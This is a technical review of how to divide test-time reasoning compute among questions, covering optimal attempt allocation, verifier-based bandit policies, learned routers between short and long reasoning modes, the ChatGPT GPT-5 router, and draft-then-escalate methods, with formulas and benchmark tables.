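The best allocation keeps giving attempts to a question until the next one is worth less than the price. To get a formula, let $r = -\ln(1-p)$, so that the chance of failing $k$ times is $e^{-rk}$, and allow $k$ to be a fraction. Setting the marginal value $r e^{-rk}$ equal to a price $\lambda$ per attempt gives

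$$k^* = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ln(r/\lambda)}{r}\right).$$

At $\lambda = 0.05$, questions with $p$ below about 4.9% get nothing. The allocation is about 3.4 attempts at $p = 0.06$, peaks at about 7.4 near $p = 0.13$, and falls to 3.8 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.7 at $p = 0.9$. Plotted against difficulty, this is an inverted U, with the most attempts going to questions of intermediate difficulty. A larger budget lowers the price and moves the peak towards harder questions. (The result is much older than language models. Bae notes its close relation to B. O. Koopman's 1957 work on how to divide the effort of a search.)

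Bae tested what happens when a system ignores this and simply gives harder questions more attempts. The study concerns whole attempts, each of which may be a long reasoning trace. The formula covers only how many attempts to make, so it can't be used to decide whether a trace should run for 1,000 tokens or 8,000.

Bae first surveyed 221 papers that divide computation unequally among inputs. Most of them allocate something other than attempts, such as reasoning length. Of the 98 that allocate repeated attempts, 46 state how the number of attempts varies with difficulty, and 32 of those give harder inputs more. At least 13 of the 221 meet a strict definition, which also requires that the method never cut back on inputs that look hopeless. The counts are approximate because language models did much of the screening and classification.

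Next, Bae replayed stored answers from open models, with an average of 16 attempts per question. The best published rule gives each question enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. A simpler rule makes the number of attempts proportional to $1 - p$. Both rules used the true success rates, so errors in estimating difficulty did not affect the results. The table shows how much of the oracle's improvement over equal allocation each rule achieved.

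| Model and questions | Mean success rate per attempt | Oracle's improvement (points) | 95% rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −1% |
| Llama-3-8B, CodeContests | 2.1% | 4.8 | 1% | −1% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 71% |

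On the hard sets, the proportional rule barely differs from equal allocation, because $1 - p$ is close to 1 for nearly every question. A third rule, which sorts questions into three tiers and gives the hardest tier the most attempts, did worse than equal allocation on most of the hard sets. For Pythia-1.4B on MATH, its loss relative to equal allocation was about a third the size of the oracle's gain.

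What counts as hard depends on the budget as well as the questions. The 95% rule captured at least half of the available improvement when the number of attempts times the mean success rate was 4 or more, and at most 13% when that product was 1.5 or less. Bae could place eight of the 13 surveyed papers on this scale, and five of those eight had easier settings that fell between about 4 and 17. Giving harder questions more attempts was probably close to optimal in those settings, so the survey doesn't show that the papers' methods were wrong on their own benchmarks.

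In these scores, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, even though this part of the study assumes the answers can't be checked. A user who has to pick one answer without a checker would gain less from the extra attempts.

### Knowing which questions are solvable

A verifier, such as a set of unit tests or a proof checker, lets the system stop working on a question as soon as it has a correct answer. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) treats dividing the budget as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The basic algorithm samples a few responses to each unsolved question, scores them, drops the questions that have a good enough response, and repeats until the budget runs out. Zuo and Zhu report improvements of up to 11.1 points on MATH-500 and 11.2 on LiveCodeBench over baselines with the same budget.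 Unlike Damani and colleagues' method, theirs needs no separately trained predictor, but it needs a sufficiently accurate way to score responses.

Bae's baseline is a similar procedure, round-robin, which tries each unsolved question once before trying any of them again. Round-robin is optimal when nothing distinguishes the questions in advance. Each failure makes a question look less promising, so the least-tried question is always the best one to try next.

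Bae compared round-robin with three standard bandit policies. The first, Thompson Sampling, draws a plausible success rate for each question from the current estimates and tries the question with the highest draw. The second tries the question with the highest optimistic estimate of its success rate, and the third tries the one whose next attempt has the highest expected value. When the policies had no information about individual questions, none beat round-robin by more than 0.3 points.

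The three policies did much better when they started with a related model's past success rates on the same questions. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B, round-robin solved 14.1% of the questions, and each of the three policies solved between 26% and 27%. The past success rates added more than 12 percentage points, and the policies differed from each other by less than one. On easier sets the policies differed by up to 4.8 points, and such information could make results worse.

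To find out how accurate the information has to be, Bae added noise to it and measured its rank correlation with the true success rates. A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the questions in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. For Pythia-1.4B, Thompson Sampling beat round-robin by 12.2 points at a correlation of 0.93, by 4.2 at 0.67 and by 0.6 at 0.42, but trailed it by 0.8 at 0.29. Thompson Sampling broke even at a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4, whereas one of the other policies needed about 0.55 to break even on MATH with Gemma-2B.

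Most ways of estimating difficulty with little compute were not good enough. Strong language models that judged difficulty from the problem text reached correlations of 0.36–0.40 with the Pythia models' success rates, which added at most 1.7 points. Drawing 16 fresh samples from a smaller model used more compute than the gain justified. Past runs of a related model reached correlations of 0.69–0.93, but they exist only for questions that come up repeatedly, as in benchmark testing or reinforcement learning, and not for new questions sent to a service.

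A high correlation isn't always enough either. Bae generated new answers from Qwen2.5 models to harder MATH-500 problems. For the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, past results from the 7-billion-parameter one had a rank correlation of 0.77, yet Thompson Sampling with those results scored 4.2 points lower than round-robin at 16 attempts per question. Round-robin already solved 91% of the problems, so only a few hard ones left room for improvement, and the imperfect information directed attempts away from those. Blending the past results with a prior that treats all questions alike removed the loss, so an operator can hedge this way when the information may be wrong.

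All of this depends on a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B, Thompson Sampling's lead fell from 11.1 points with a perfect verifier to 6.7 when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and to 0.6 at 5%. At that 5% rate, the verifier has a 56% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer in 16 attempts at a question the model can't solve. Round-robin then also stops using tokens on that question, but only because the verifier accepted a wrong answer, which the system returns. A verifier that rejected 20% of correct answers did not cause similar damage.

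Unit tests and proof checkers usually meet this standard, but learned reward models, which score an answer without running or proving anything, often don't. Bae tested nine reward models on hard questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, and they performed close to chance. On MATH-500, one reward model gave about half the improvement that a perfect verifier would. Bae tested only models of up to 70 billion parameters, many of them several years old, so these numbers may not hold for the strongest reasoning models.

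### Reasoning traces that pay off only near the end

Repeated attempts at a question have diminishing returns, so a system can allocate them one at a time. Extending a single reasoning trace often doesn't have diminishing returns, because the first 1,000 tokens may add nothing if the model needs 3,000 to reach an answer. If two such questions share 3,000 tokens, an even split solves neither, while giving all the tokens to one may solve it.

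Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, built an allocation method, CLEAR, around this threshold. In their model, a trace for question $i$ is worth nothing until it reaches a length $\tau_i$. After that, its value at length $t$ is

$$\phi_i(t) = \alpha\,(t - \tau_i)\,e^{-\beta(t - \tau_i)},$$

which rises quickly, peaks and then declines. Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the value rises and $\beta$ how soon it declines. Setting the slope equal to the price $\lambda$ gives the best length for any question worth attempting:

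$$t_i^* = \tau_i + \frac{1}{\beta}\left[1 - W\!\left(\frac{\lambda e}{\alpha}\right)\right].$$

$W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $we^w$. The system then checks whether the trace is worth all its tokens, including those before the threshold. If $\phi_i(t_i^*)$ is not greater than $\lambda t_i^*$, the question gets no tokens.

In practice, CLEAR uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every question in a batch and predicts only $\tau_i$ from the question's text, using a predictor trained on the lengths of the model's past solutions. The term after $\tau_i$ is then the same for every question, and so is the value of a finished trace. The method therefore answers only the questions with predicted lengths below a cutoff, and gives each its predicted length plus a fixed allowance. It doesn't estimate whether the model would get the question right if it finished.

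Wan and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several mixes of mathematics questions. The table gives accuracy on a balanced mix of 500 questions at four average budgets.

| Method | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cap for every question | 3.0% | 12.4% | 17.4% | 21.6% |
| Cap proportional to predicted length | 0.6% | 4.6% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
| Shortest predicted length first | 14.2% | 15.6% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
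| CLEAR | 14.6% | 16.4% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
| Oracle, using true lengths | 19.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 26.0% |

At 256 tokens, most of the benefit comes from abandoning some questions. Taking the shortest questions first does almost as well as CLEAR, as the reduction above would suggest. At 512 tokens, an even simpler rule, dropping the longer half of the questions, beats CLEAR with 17.0%. Giving longer questions proportionally higher caps is the worst choice at both budgets because it moves tokens to the traces least likely to finish.

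By 1,024 tokens, the advantage over a uniform cap was only 1.4 points. On the larger Qwen3-30B, CLEAR's lead was never more than 2.4 points, and at 4,096 tokens the proportional rule beat CLEAR on all four mixes. Abandoning questions therefore helps mainly when the budget is far too small for the model's usual traces.

A service that must answer every user has to give every question some tokens. It can use the short mode as a minimum and reserve the long mode for questions where the improvement justifies the extra tokens, as in the example with questions A to D. Wan and colleagues didn't test that option, but they did test a baseline that told the model to keep its response within its cap. That baseline scored 3.8% at 256 tokens, barely better than a uniform cap.

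### When some errors cost more than others

So far, every correct answer has counted equally. If a wrong answer to question $x$ does harm $w_x$, the price rule multiplies the gain from reasoning by $w_x$ before dividing by the extra tokens. In the four-question example, suppose an error on C does ten times as much harm as an error on any other question. C's weighted gain rises from 0.04 to 0.40, which is more than D's 0.20, so B and C now get the long mode.

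*Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. It used the recorded results of 16 public coding systems, with the four weakest as the low-budget option and the four strongest as the high-budget one. Each rule could send 25% of the tasks to the high-budget option. A language model rated how harmful a faulty fix would be, from 0 (a cosmetic problem) to 2 (something like silent data corruption), and these ratings served as the weights.

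| Rule for choosing the 25% | Accuracy | Success on the most harmful class | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured difficulty | 5.4% | 6.8% | 268.3 |
| Random | 18.0% | 19.4% | 231.2 |
| Predicted difficulty | 18.1% | 29.0% | 224.0 |
| Predicted harm | 18.4% | 51.1% | 209.8 |
| Predicted harm × measured gain | 27.4% | 50.6% | 186.0 |

Random choice beat measured difficulty by a wide margin. It also won on plain accuracy, so the unequal weighting of errors doesn't explain the result. This happened because He and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by the share of the 16 systems that failed it. Every system failed on the same 76 of the 300 tasks, so the 75 tasks the rule sent to the expensive systems were all ones that none of them could solve. Difficulty predicted from the bug report avoided this problem, matching random choice on accuracy with a slightly lower weighted loss.

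Dividing the budget by predicted harm shifted success towards the tasks that mattered most but didn't raise overall accuracy. Only the last rule did both, and it can't be used in practice because it requires the measured gain for each task. He et al. estimate that using the same results to choose tasks and to score them inflates this kind of rule's advantage over a difficulty-based rule by 6–7 percentage points. They couldn't predict the gain from the bug report alone, so their practical rule leaves the gain out.

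Difficulty is a useful guide for some sets of questions. On SWE-bench Lite, it had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the gain from the stronger systems, but on 150 MATH problems the correlation was +0.26, and choosing by difficulty worked best. The higher-compute option solved 82% of those problems, compared with 65% for the lower-compute one, so it could solve many of the hard ones. In a simulation on the same problems, the most serious errors had to be between 10 and 30 times as serious as the least serious before choosing by the seriousness of errors did better than choosing by difficulty.

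Using a stronger system is different from reasoning longer, so He and colleagues also ran a test with a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they gave some tasks eight attempts and the rest one, the rules ranked as before, with predicted harm ahead of random choice and random choice ahead of difficulty. Changing the reasoning length, however, made no consistent difference, and no rule for allocating reasoning can help where longer reasoning has no measurable gain. The success rate on 80 tasks was 10.0%, 6.4%, 10.0%, 15.0% and 10.0% as the limit on reasoning rose from 1,024 to 16,000 tokens.

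## Predicting from the question which mode it needs

The price rule requires each question's gain from reasoning, which is unknown for a new question. An external router, trained on questions with known answers, estimates this gain before the model starts to answer.

### Building a router

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkSwitcher*, built routers for three open reasoning models. Their method has five steps:

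1. Run the model eight times in each mode on every training question and check the answers.
2. Use the share of correct answers in each mode as an estimate of $p_{\text{short}}$ and $p_{\text{long}}$.
3. Train a small network to predict both shares from the question's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents the text internally.
4. Choose a threshold $\tau$ for the predicted gain.
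5. Send each new question to the long mode if its predicted gain is at least $\tau$, and otherwise to the short mode.

In training, the network minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\hat p_{\text{short}} - p_{\text{short}})^2 + (\hat p_{\text{long}} - p_{\text{long}})^2\big] + w\,(\hat g - g)^2,$$

where a hat marks a prediction and $g$ is the gain. The last term is there because the decision depends only on the gain, and two small errors in opposite directions can add up to a large one. Liang and colleagues scored each router by its advantage over a random mixture across the range of costs. The score was 167 without the last term, 199 with $w = 1$ and 166 with $w = 2$, so the benefit depends on tuning.

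The operator runs the router on a sample of typical questions and adjusts $\tau$ until mean token use matches the budget. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the short mode averaged 1,079 tokens and the long mode 7,617. A budget of 5,000 therefore allows the long mode on about 60% of questions, which puts $\tau$ near the 40th percentile of predicted gains. This is only a starting point, because the selected questions may have longer or shorter traces than average. *ThinkSwitcher* also ignores how token use varies between questions, whereas the price rule would divide by each question's token use. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router by Guo and colleagues that learns from token use as well as accuracy.

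On average over seven sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.8% with the router, using 5,405 tokens. It scored 64.6% when it always reasoned, and choosing modes at random with the same number of tokens would give a score of about 58.3%.

In Liang and colleagues' results for this model, the router cut token use by 38% on AIME 2025, compared with 17% on GSM8K and 9% on MATH-500, which are far easier. This pattern doesn't fit their explanation that the savings come from shorter reasoning on simple questions. A likely reason for the larger cut on AIME is that the model fails many of its problems in both modes, so their predicted gain is low, and failed traces tend to be the longest.

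Most of the router's overhead comes from labelling its training questions. Eight runs in each mode take about 15,400 tokens for a typical GSM8K question, and the router later saves 283 tokens on each GSM8K question it handles. It therefore has to handle about 55 such questions for every training question to save as many tokens as the labelling used. Running the router adds very little computation, about 10 million arithmetic operations compared with some 76 trillion for the model's response.

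### What the training label should measure

Running only the short mode and labeling a question "hard" when the answer is wrong uses less compute than running both modes, but it gives the same label to questions the model could answer with longer reasoning and questions it can't answer in either mode. A router trained on these labels learns to send both kinds to the long mode.

Running each mode only once causes a different problem, noisy labels. Suppose the model gets a question right half the time in either mode, so the true gain is zero. In a single pair of runs, the long mode alone is correct in 25% of cases, the other mode alone is correct in 25%, and the results match in the rest. If the label is the difference between the two results (1, −1 or 0), it is right on average. A network trained on many similar questions can then learn that the gain is zero, but it needs more questions than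 it would if each mode were run several times.

Yes-or-no labels can lead a router to rank questions wrongly. Suppose a question is labeled "yes" when the long mode got it right and the short mode got it wrong, with one independent attempt in each mode. If each mode has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the question gets a "yes" 25% of the time, even though reasoning doesn't improve its chance of success. A question on which reasoning raises that chance from 0 to 20% gets a "yes" only 20% of the time. A router trained on these labels would rank the first question above the second, no matter how much data it had.

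Liang and colleagues used the difference in success rates between modes. Their score rose from about 174 with one run per mode to 199 with eight, and sixteen runs added little more. Estimates from eight runs are still noisy. For a question with a 50% success rate, the standard error of the estimated gain is 25 percentage points, several times their thresholds of 3 to 5 points. The network works despite this noise only because it averages over many questions.

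### What the router reads

The simplest routers read only the question's text. In *When to Reason*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT, a small text model, to classify requests by intent so that reasoning is turned on only for some of them. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, accuracy was 58.6% with the router and 48.3% without it, and token use was 48.5% lower with the router. Results were mixed in mathematics and biology. The comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers ran the model directly in six configurations and don't say which one the 48.3% comes from. They also trained the classifier on about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, roughly the size of the whole benchmark, so it had probably seen the test questions and their subjects.

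Liang and colleagues also trained a ModernBERT router to pick the mode with the higher success rate. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 60.7%, while randomly mixing the modes with the same number of tokens would score about 60.1%. It assigned short answers to nearly all GSM8K questions and the long mode to every AIME 2025 problem, much as a router based on difficulty would.

Another easy method is to ask the model, as the basic router that Ning and colleagues tested does. In *CP-Router*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether each question needed a separate reasoning model. Routing by its answers was less accurate than random routing with similar token savings on four of six benchmarks, and about one point more accurate on the other two.

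Su and colleagues got more from the probabilities that the model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. Their method, conformal prediction, first uses questions with known answers to find a cutoff that the correct option passes a chosen share of the time, say 80%. For a new question, it keeps every option above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.15 and the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, one option remains and the system accepts it. If they are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, two remain and the question goes to the reasoning model. (The 80% holds across all questions. It doesn't guarantee that 80% of the accepted answers are right.)

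On elementary mathematics, *CP-Router* scored 92.4% and used 22.8% fewer tokens than always reasoning, which scored 93.4%. Random routing with the same savings would score about 83%. A plain cutoff on the top option's probability did almost as well as *CP-Router*, scoring 92.1% and saving 20.8%, so the statistics built on the probabilities add little. On four of the six benchmarks, *CP-Router* saved less than 8% of the tokens.

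A router can also use the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict whether a model would solve a question. The table compares these probes with predictors that use only the question's words or length. Each score is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen solved question above a randomly chosen unsolved one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

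| Model, on mathematics | Accuracy | Activations | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Activations win in every row, but all three predictors get worse as the model reasons more. That is a problem for routing, because estimating the gain requires predicting success in the long mode as well as the short one. (A small nonlinear network recovered some of the loss, scoring 0.76 at high effort.)

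The activations also contain information about two kinds of difficulty. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition, probes predicted how hard students found a problem with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. The model's own difficulty still predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty did.

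In *Self-Route*, He, Ding and colleagues (2025) had the model first write a very brief plan, which averaged 67 to 172 tokens with Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the benchmark. The router, a linear classifier, then used the model's activations to estimate the probability that the short mode would give the right answer. For Qwen3-8B, they report 54% fewer tokens than always reasoning, with average accuracy falling from 84.5% to 82.6%.

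Those figures use different averages. Accuracy is averaged equally over five benchmarks, so 30 AIME problems matter as much as 1,319 GSM8K questions, while the token count weights each benchmark by its size. If every question counts equally in both, the router scores 91.2% with 1,309 tokens, and a random mixture using the same number of tokens would score about 90.8%. The token counts also seem to leave out the plan. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a short answer took 308 tokens and the plan took 67, but the reported total is 324.

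*Self-Route* predicts when the short mode will fail, so it should do worst where both modes fail on many questions. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B answered 49.5% of questions correctly in the short mode and 56.6% in the long mode. The router scored 53.6% and used almost as many tokens as always reasoning. A random mixture of the two modes using the same number of tokens would score about 55.6%, although the difference is only four of the 198 questions.

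Sonata, the system in *Adaptive Thinking* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), predicts self-consistency, meaning how often the model's answers would agree if it reasoned through the question several times. It makes this prediction from the model's last layer while the model processes the question, then assigns more reasoning to questions with low predicted agreement. It needs neither the plan nor correct answers. On models as large as Qwen3-235B, it used 20–60% fewer reasoning tokens at the same accuracy and added less than 0.1% to the computation.

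Agreement among a model's answers is still only a proxy for the gain from more reasoning. When the model guesses at an obscure fact, it gives a different answer each time, but more reasoning won't help. The model can also make the same mistake every time, so its answers agree even though it needs more reasoning.

### Dividing tokens by predicted success

In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) predict how the probability of a correct answer to each question changes with the number of reasoning tokens, instead of choosing between two modes. They generated 100 reasoning traces for each GSM8K question with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Every 16 tokens, up to 256, they inserted a sentence that forced the model to answer. The share of correct answers at each point gave 16 success probabilities per question.

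They then trained a small network to predict these 16 numbers from the activations of a single layer, and repeated this for all 28 layers. The middle layers worked best. Layer 16 reached a correlation of 0.742 with the true probabilities on the test questions, while the earliest and latest layers stayed below about 0.6. A version of the language model fine-tuned to predict the numbers from the question's text reached 0.444.

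A greedy rule divides the tokens. Every question starts with 16 tokens, and each further batch of 16 goes to the question with the largest predicted increase in success. The rule stops when the budget runs out or the network predicts no further increase for any question.

With predicted probabilities, the greedy rule beat an even split at average budgets of 16 to 96 tokens per question, with the largest gains below about 48. Somewhere between 96 and 128 tokens, the even split became more accurate, and it remained so at larger budgets. The greedy rule stayed ahead when it used the true probabilities, so prediction errors caused the reversal.

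The same prediction errors do more harm as the budget grows, as an example with two identical questions shows. Suppose the model solves each question with probability 0 without reasoning tokens, 0.20 after 64, 0.90 after 128 and 0.92 after 192. With 128 tokens in total, an even split gives 0.40 expected correct answers, while giving all the tokens to either question gives 0.90. A useless predictor would therefore help as much as a perfect one, since it doesn't matter which question it picks. With 256 tokens, an even split gives 1.80. A predictor that wrongly moves 64 tokens from one question to the other lowers this to 1.12, because the first question's probability falls by 0.70 and the second's rises by only 0.02.

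At tight budgets, part of the improvement may come simply from splitting the tokens unevenly, and a random uneven split would have been a useful control. At looser budgets, most questions already have enough tokens and the remaining gains are small, so the largest predicted gains are mostly overestimates, and the greedy rule picks those. The rule can also leave tokens unused if the network wrongly predicts that no question would benefit.

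Coarser predictions beat question-by-question ones at every budget Brown and colleagues tested. They sorted the training questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's success at 256 tokens, and calculated an average curve for each class. They then fine-tuned a model to predict the class from the text, and searched for the best number of tokens per class. Their best result was 7.9 points above an even split, more than half the distance to the oracle allocation. The oracle allocation put most of the tokens on easy questions when the budget was small, and more on medium and hard ones only as the budget grew.

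The classifier was right only 66.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for always answering "medium". Such a weak classifier was probably enough because averaging over a class removes much of the noise. OpenAI's o4-mini, given one example of each class, was right 41.6% of the time. The "hard" example in its prompt was to work out how far someone runs in a week of three sessions, each with three 60-metre sprints. The label is based on the small model's failures, although few people would call the question hard.

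All of these budgets are very small. Under a 256-token cap, Qwen3-8B's short mode easily beat its long mode on GSM8K. Brown and colleagues didn't test answering directly, which might have beaten every way of dividing the reasoning.

### Two kinds of misrouting

A router can send a question to the short mode when it needed the long one, or to the long mode when it didn't. The first error loses a correct answer with probability $g$ but frees tokens for other questions. The second wastes tokens that other questions could have used. If $\Delta c$ is the number of extra tokens and $\lambda$ their price, either error costs

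$$|g - \lambda\,\Delta c|.$$

In the earlier example with questions A to D, a long trace used 4,000 extra tokens, which were worth 0.12 when valued at 0.03 per 1,000. Sending B to the short mode gives up a gain of 0.45 and saves tokens worth 0.12, a net loss of 0.33. Sending A to the long mode gains 0.02 but uses tokens worth 0.12, a net loss of 0.10. With a generous budget, the value placed on each token is close to zero, so an unneeded long trace does almost no harm, while skipping a useful one gives up its full gain. Unneeded long traces do more harm as the budget tightens.

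The share of questions that a router classifies correctly counts sending a hard question to the short mode the same as sending an easy one to the long mode, so it hides the difference in harm between these errors. He, Ding and colleagues trained a second *Self-Route* classifier on GSM8K alone, without the harder problems in their main training set. On a mixed test set, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 83% for the main classifier. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same with either classifier (94.1% and 94.3%). On AIME 2024, its accuracy fell from 76.7% (23 problems) with the main classifier to 33.3% (10 problems) with the second, which sent many problems that needed the long mode to the short one. Mixing the two modes at random with the same token use would also score 33.3%. A developer who tested the second classifier only on questions like its training data would have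 missed this drop.

That failure happened within mathematics, when the questions became harder. There is less evidence about what happens when the subject changes. *ThinkSwitcher* was tested only on mathematics, and *Self-Route*, after training mostly on mathematics, did no better than a random mixture on GPQA's science questions. Li and colleagues report that Sonata transfers across tasks.

Changing the model causes problems for any trained router, because the router's labels record what one model could do in two particular modes. If the new model has a better short mode, the long mode adds less on many questions, but a router trained on the old labels would keep sending them to the long mode. Changing the effort level of the same model can also matter. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's effort from low to high, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and human difficulty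 fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. Routers that use activations depend on one model's layers, and only someone who runs the model can use them. Customers of a commercial service have to use the question's text or the model's output.

### The router in ChatGPT

OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which is a slightly different problem from choosing a mode within one model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on users' decisions to switch models, their preferences between responses, and measured correctness.

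Correctness is the only one of these training signals that directly measures how much reasoning helps, and it does so only if OpenAI compares both models on similar questions. Preferences also depend on speed and tone. Users who switch models reveal only the mistakes they notice, and someone who gets a fast, confident, wrong answer may not notice the error.

GPT-5's launch went badly, partly because the router malfunctioned on the first day, according to AiNews' *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. But many of the complaints had little to do with routing accuracy. Users missed the older models GPT-5 had replaced, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, and some had grown attached to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring back GPT-4o, raise the limits on reasoning and show which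 model was answering, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI also restored a menu of Auto, Fast and Thinking, so users could overrule the router.

OpenAI's GPT-5 router increased the use of reasoning, because most users had previously got the fast model by default. The share of users who used reasoning rose from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the Plus plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Whether a router saves tokens depends on what it replaces, and this one replaced a service that mostly used the short mode, so it raised costs and made some users wait longer.

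In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described this as a way to save money. The published figures on how often people used reasoning can't show how often the router was right to choose it.

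## Answering briefly first and reasoning longer only if needed

Escalation runs the short mode first and moves the question to the long mode only if the result looks unreliable, whereas a router that reads only the question must predict how well the short mode will do. Nie and colleagues' cascade escalates when a short answer hits its length cap. That signal is lost once nearly every short answer finishes within the cap, so other methods compare several answers or use the model's probabilities.

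### Two drafts and a check for agreement

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, rely on agreement between short answers. Their method has four steps and needs no labelled questions:

1. The model answers the question twice in the short mode, with some randomness so that the two drafts can differ.
2. If both drafts reach the same answer, the system returns it.
3. If they differ, the system uses the drafts' entropy to set a limit on the reasoning trace.
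4. The model reasons up to that limit, then writes its answer in a separate call.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For $K$ drafts, where draft $k$ has $T_k$ tokens and $p_t^{(k)}(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, the average is

$$H = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\sum_{v} p_t^{(k)}(v)\,\log p_t^{(k)}(v).$$

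Lee and colleagues used 100 mathematics problems, 71 of which are also in their test set, to fit a curve that predicts longer traces at higher entropy. They multiply the predicted length by 1.5 as a safety margin.

They tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the mathematics only. DART was at least as accurate as always reasoning in 13 of the 14 combinations, with 32–73% fewer reasoning tokens. Those savings leave out the cost of the drafts. For Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues also report savings with all tokens counted:

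| Questions | Short mode | Long mode | DART | Reasoning tokens saved | All tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.6% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 67% | 35% |
| OlympiadBench | 49.8% | 71.5% | 69.8% | 45% | 9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 60.4% | 59.1% | 78.7% | 55% | 52% |

On MATH-500, a random mixture of the two modes with the same total tokens would score about 81%. DART scores well above that, even with the tokens for its drafts counted, but its lead over always reasoning is not statistically significant. On the harder OlympiadBench, the random mixture would score about 68.4%, and DART leads it by 1.4 points, or eight of 572 problems.

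The programming results are harder to interpret because DART uses the benchmark's own tests both to accept programs and to score them. It accepts an answer only if both drafts pass, so every accepted program is automatically scored as correct. When Lee and colleagues used half of HumanEval's tests for routing and all of them for scoring, between 92.5% and 98.1% of accepted programs were correct, depending on the model, and accuracy fell by at most 3.7 points. The gains therefore mostly remain, but they apply only to users who already have tests.

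DART's accuracy depends mostly on checking whether the drafts agree. Removing the entropy step left accuracy unchanged in nine of the 14 combinations and changed it by at most two points in the rest. Entropy was also a weak signal for choosing the mode. A trained router that used the drafts' entropy and length scored 68.4% on MATH-500, and adding agreement between the drafts as an input raised this to 84.0%. When asked to check its own drafts in a pilot, Qwen3-8B identified only 22.2% of the wrong ones.

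### When the drafts cost more than they save

Suppose each of $K$ drafts costs $c_s$ tokens, a long response costs $c_l$, and the system accepts the drafts on a share $a$ of questions. Every question pays for the drafts, and a share $1-a$ also pays for the long mode. Escalation is cheaper than always reasoning if

$$K c_s + (1-a)\,c_l < c_l, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad a > \frac{K c_s}{c_l}.$$

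With three drafts of 500 tokens each and a long response of 4,500, the system saves tokens only if it accepts a drafted answer on more than a third of questions. If it accepts one on half of them, it averages 3,750 tokens per question, 17% fewer than if it always gave the long response. If it accepts one on only a quarter, it averages 4,875 tokens, more than the long response alone would use.

This condition is slightly too generous because the questions that escalate tend to have longer traces. On MATH-500, DART's drafts and final answers used about 1,730 tokens per question, compared with 5,382 for always reasoning, so the break-even point was 32%. DART accepted 78% of questions, which gives a predicted saving of 46%. The real saving was 35% because the questions that escalated needed about 7,900 reasoning tokens each, compared with an average of 5,343 over all questions.

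The exact condition replaces $c_l$ with $c_{\text{acc}}$, the mean cost of the long mode on the questions the system accepts, since those are the only long responses it avoids:

$$a > \frac{K c_s}{c_{\text{acc}}}.$$

For DART on MATH-500, $c_{\text{acc}}$ was about 4,600 tokens, which raises the break-even point to about 38%.

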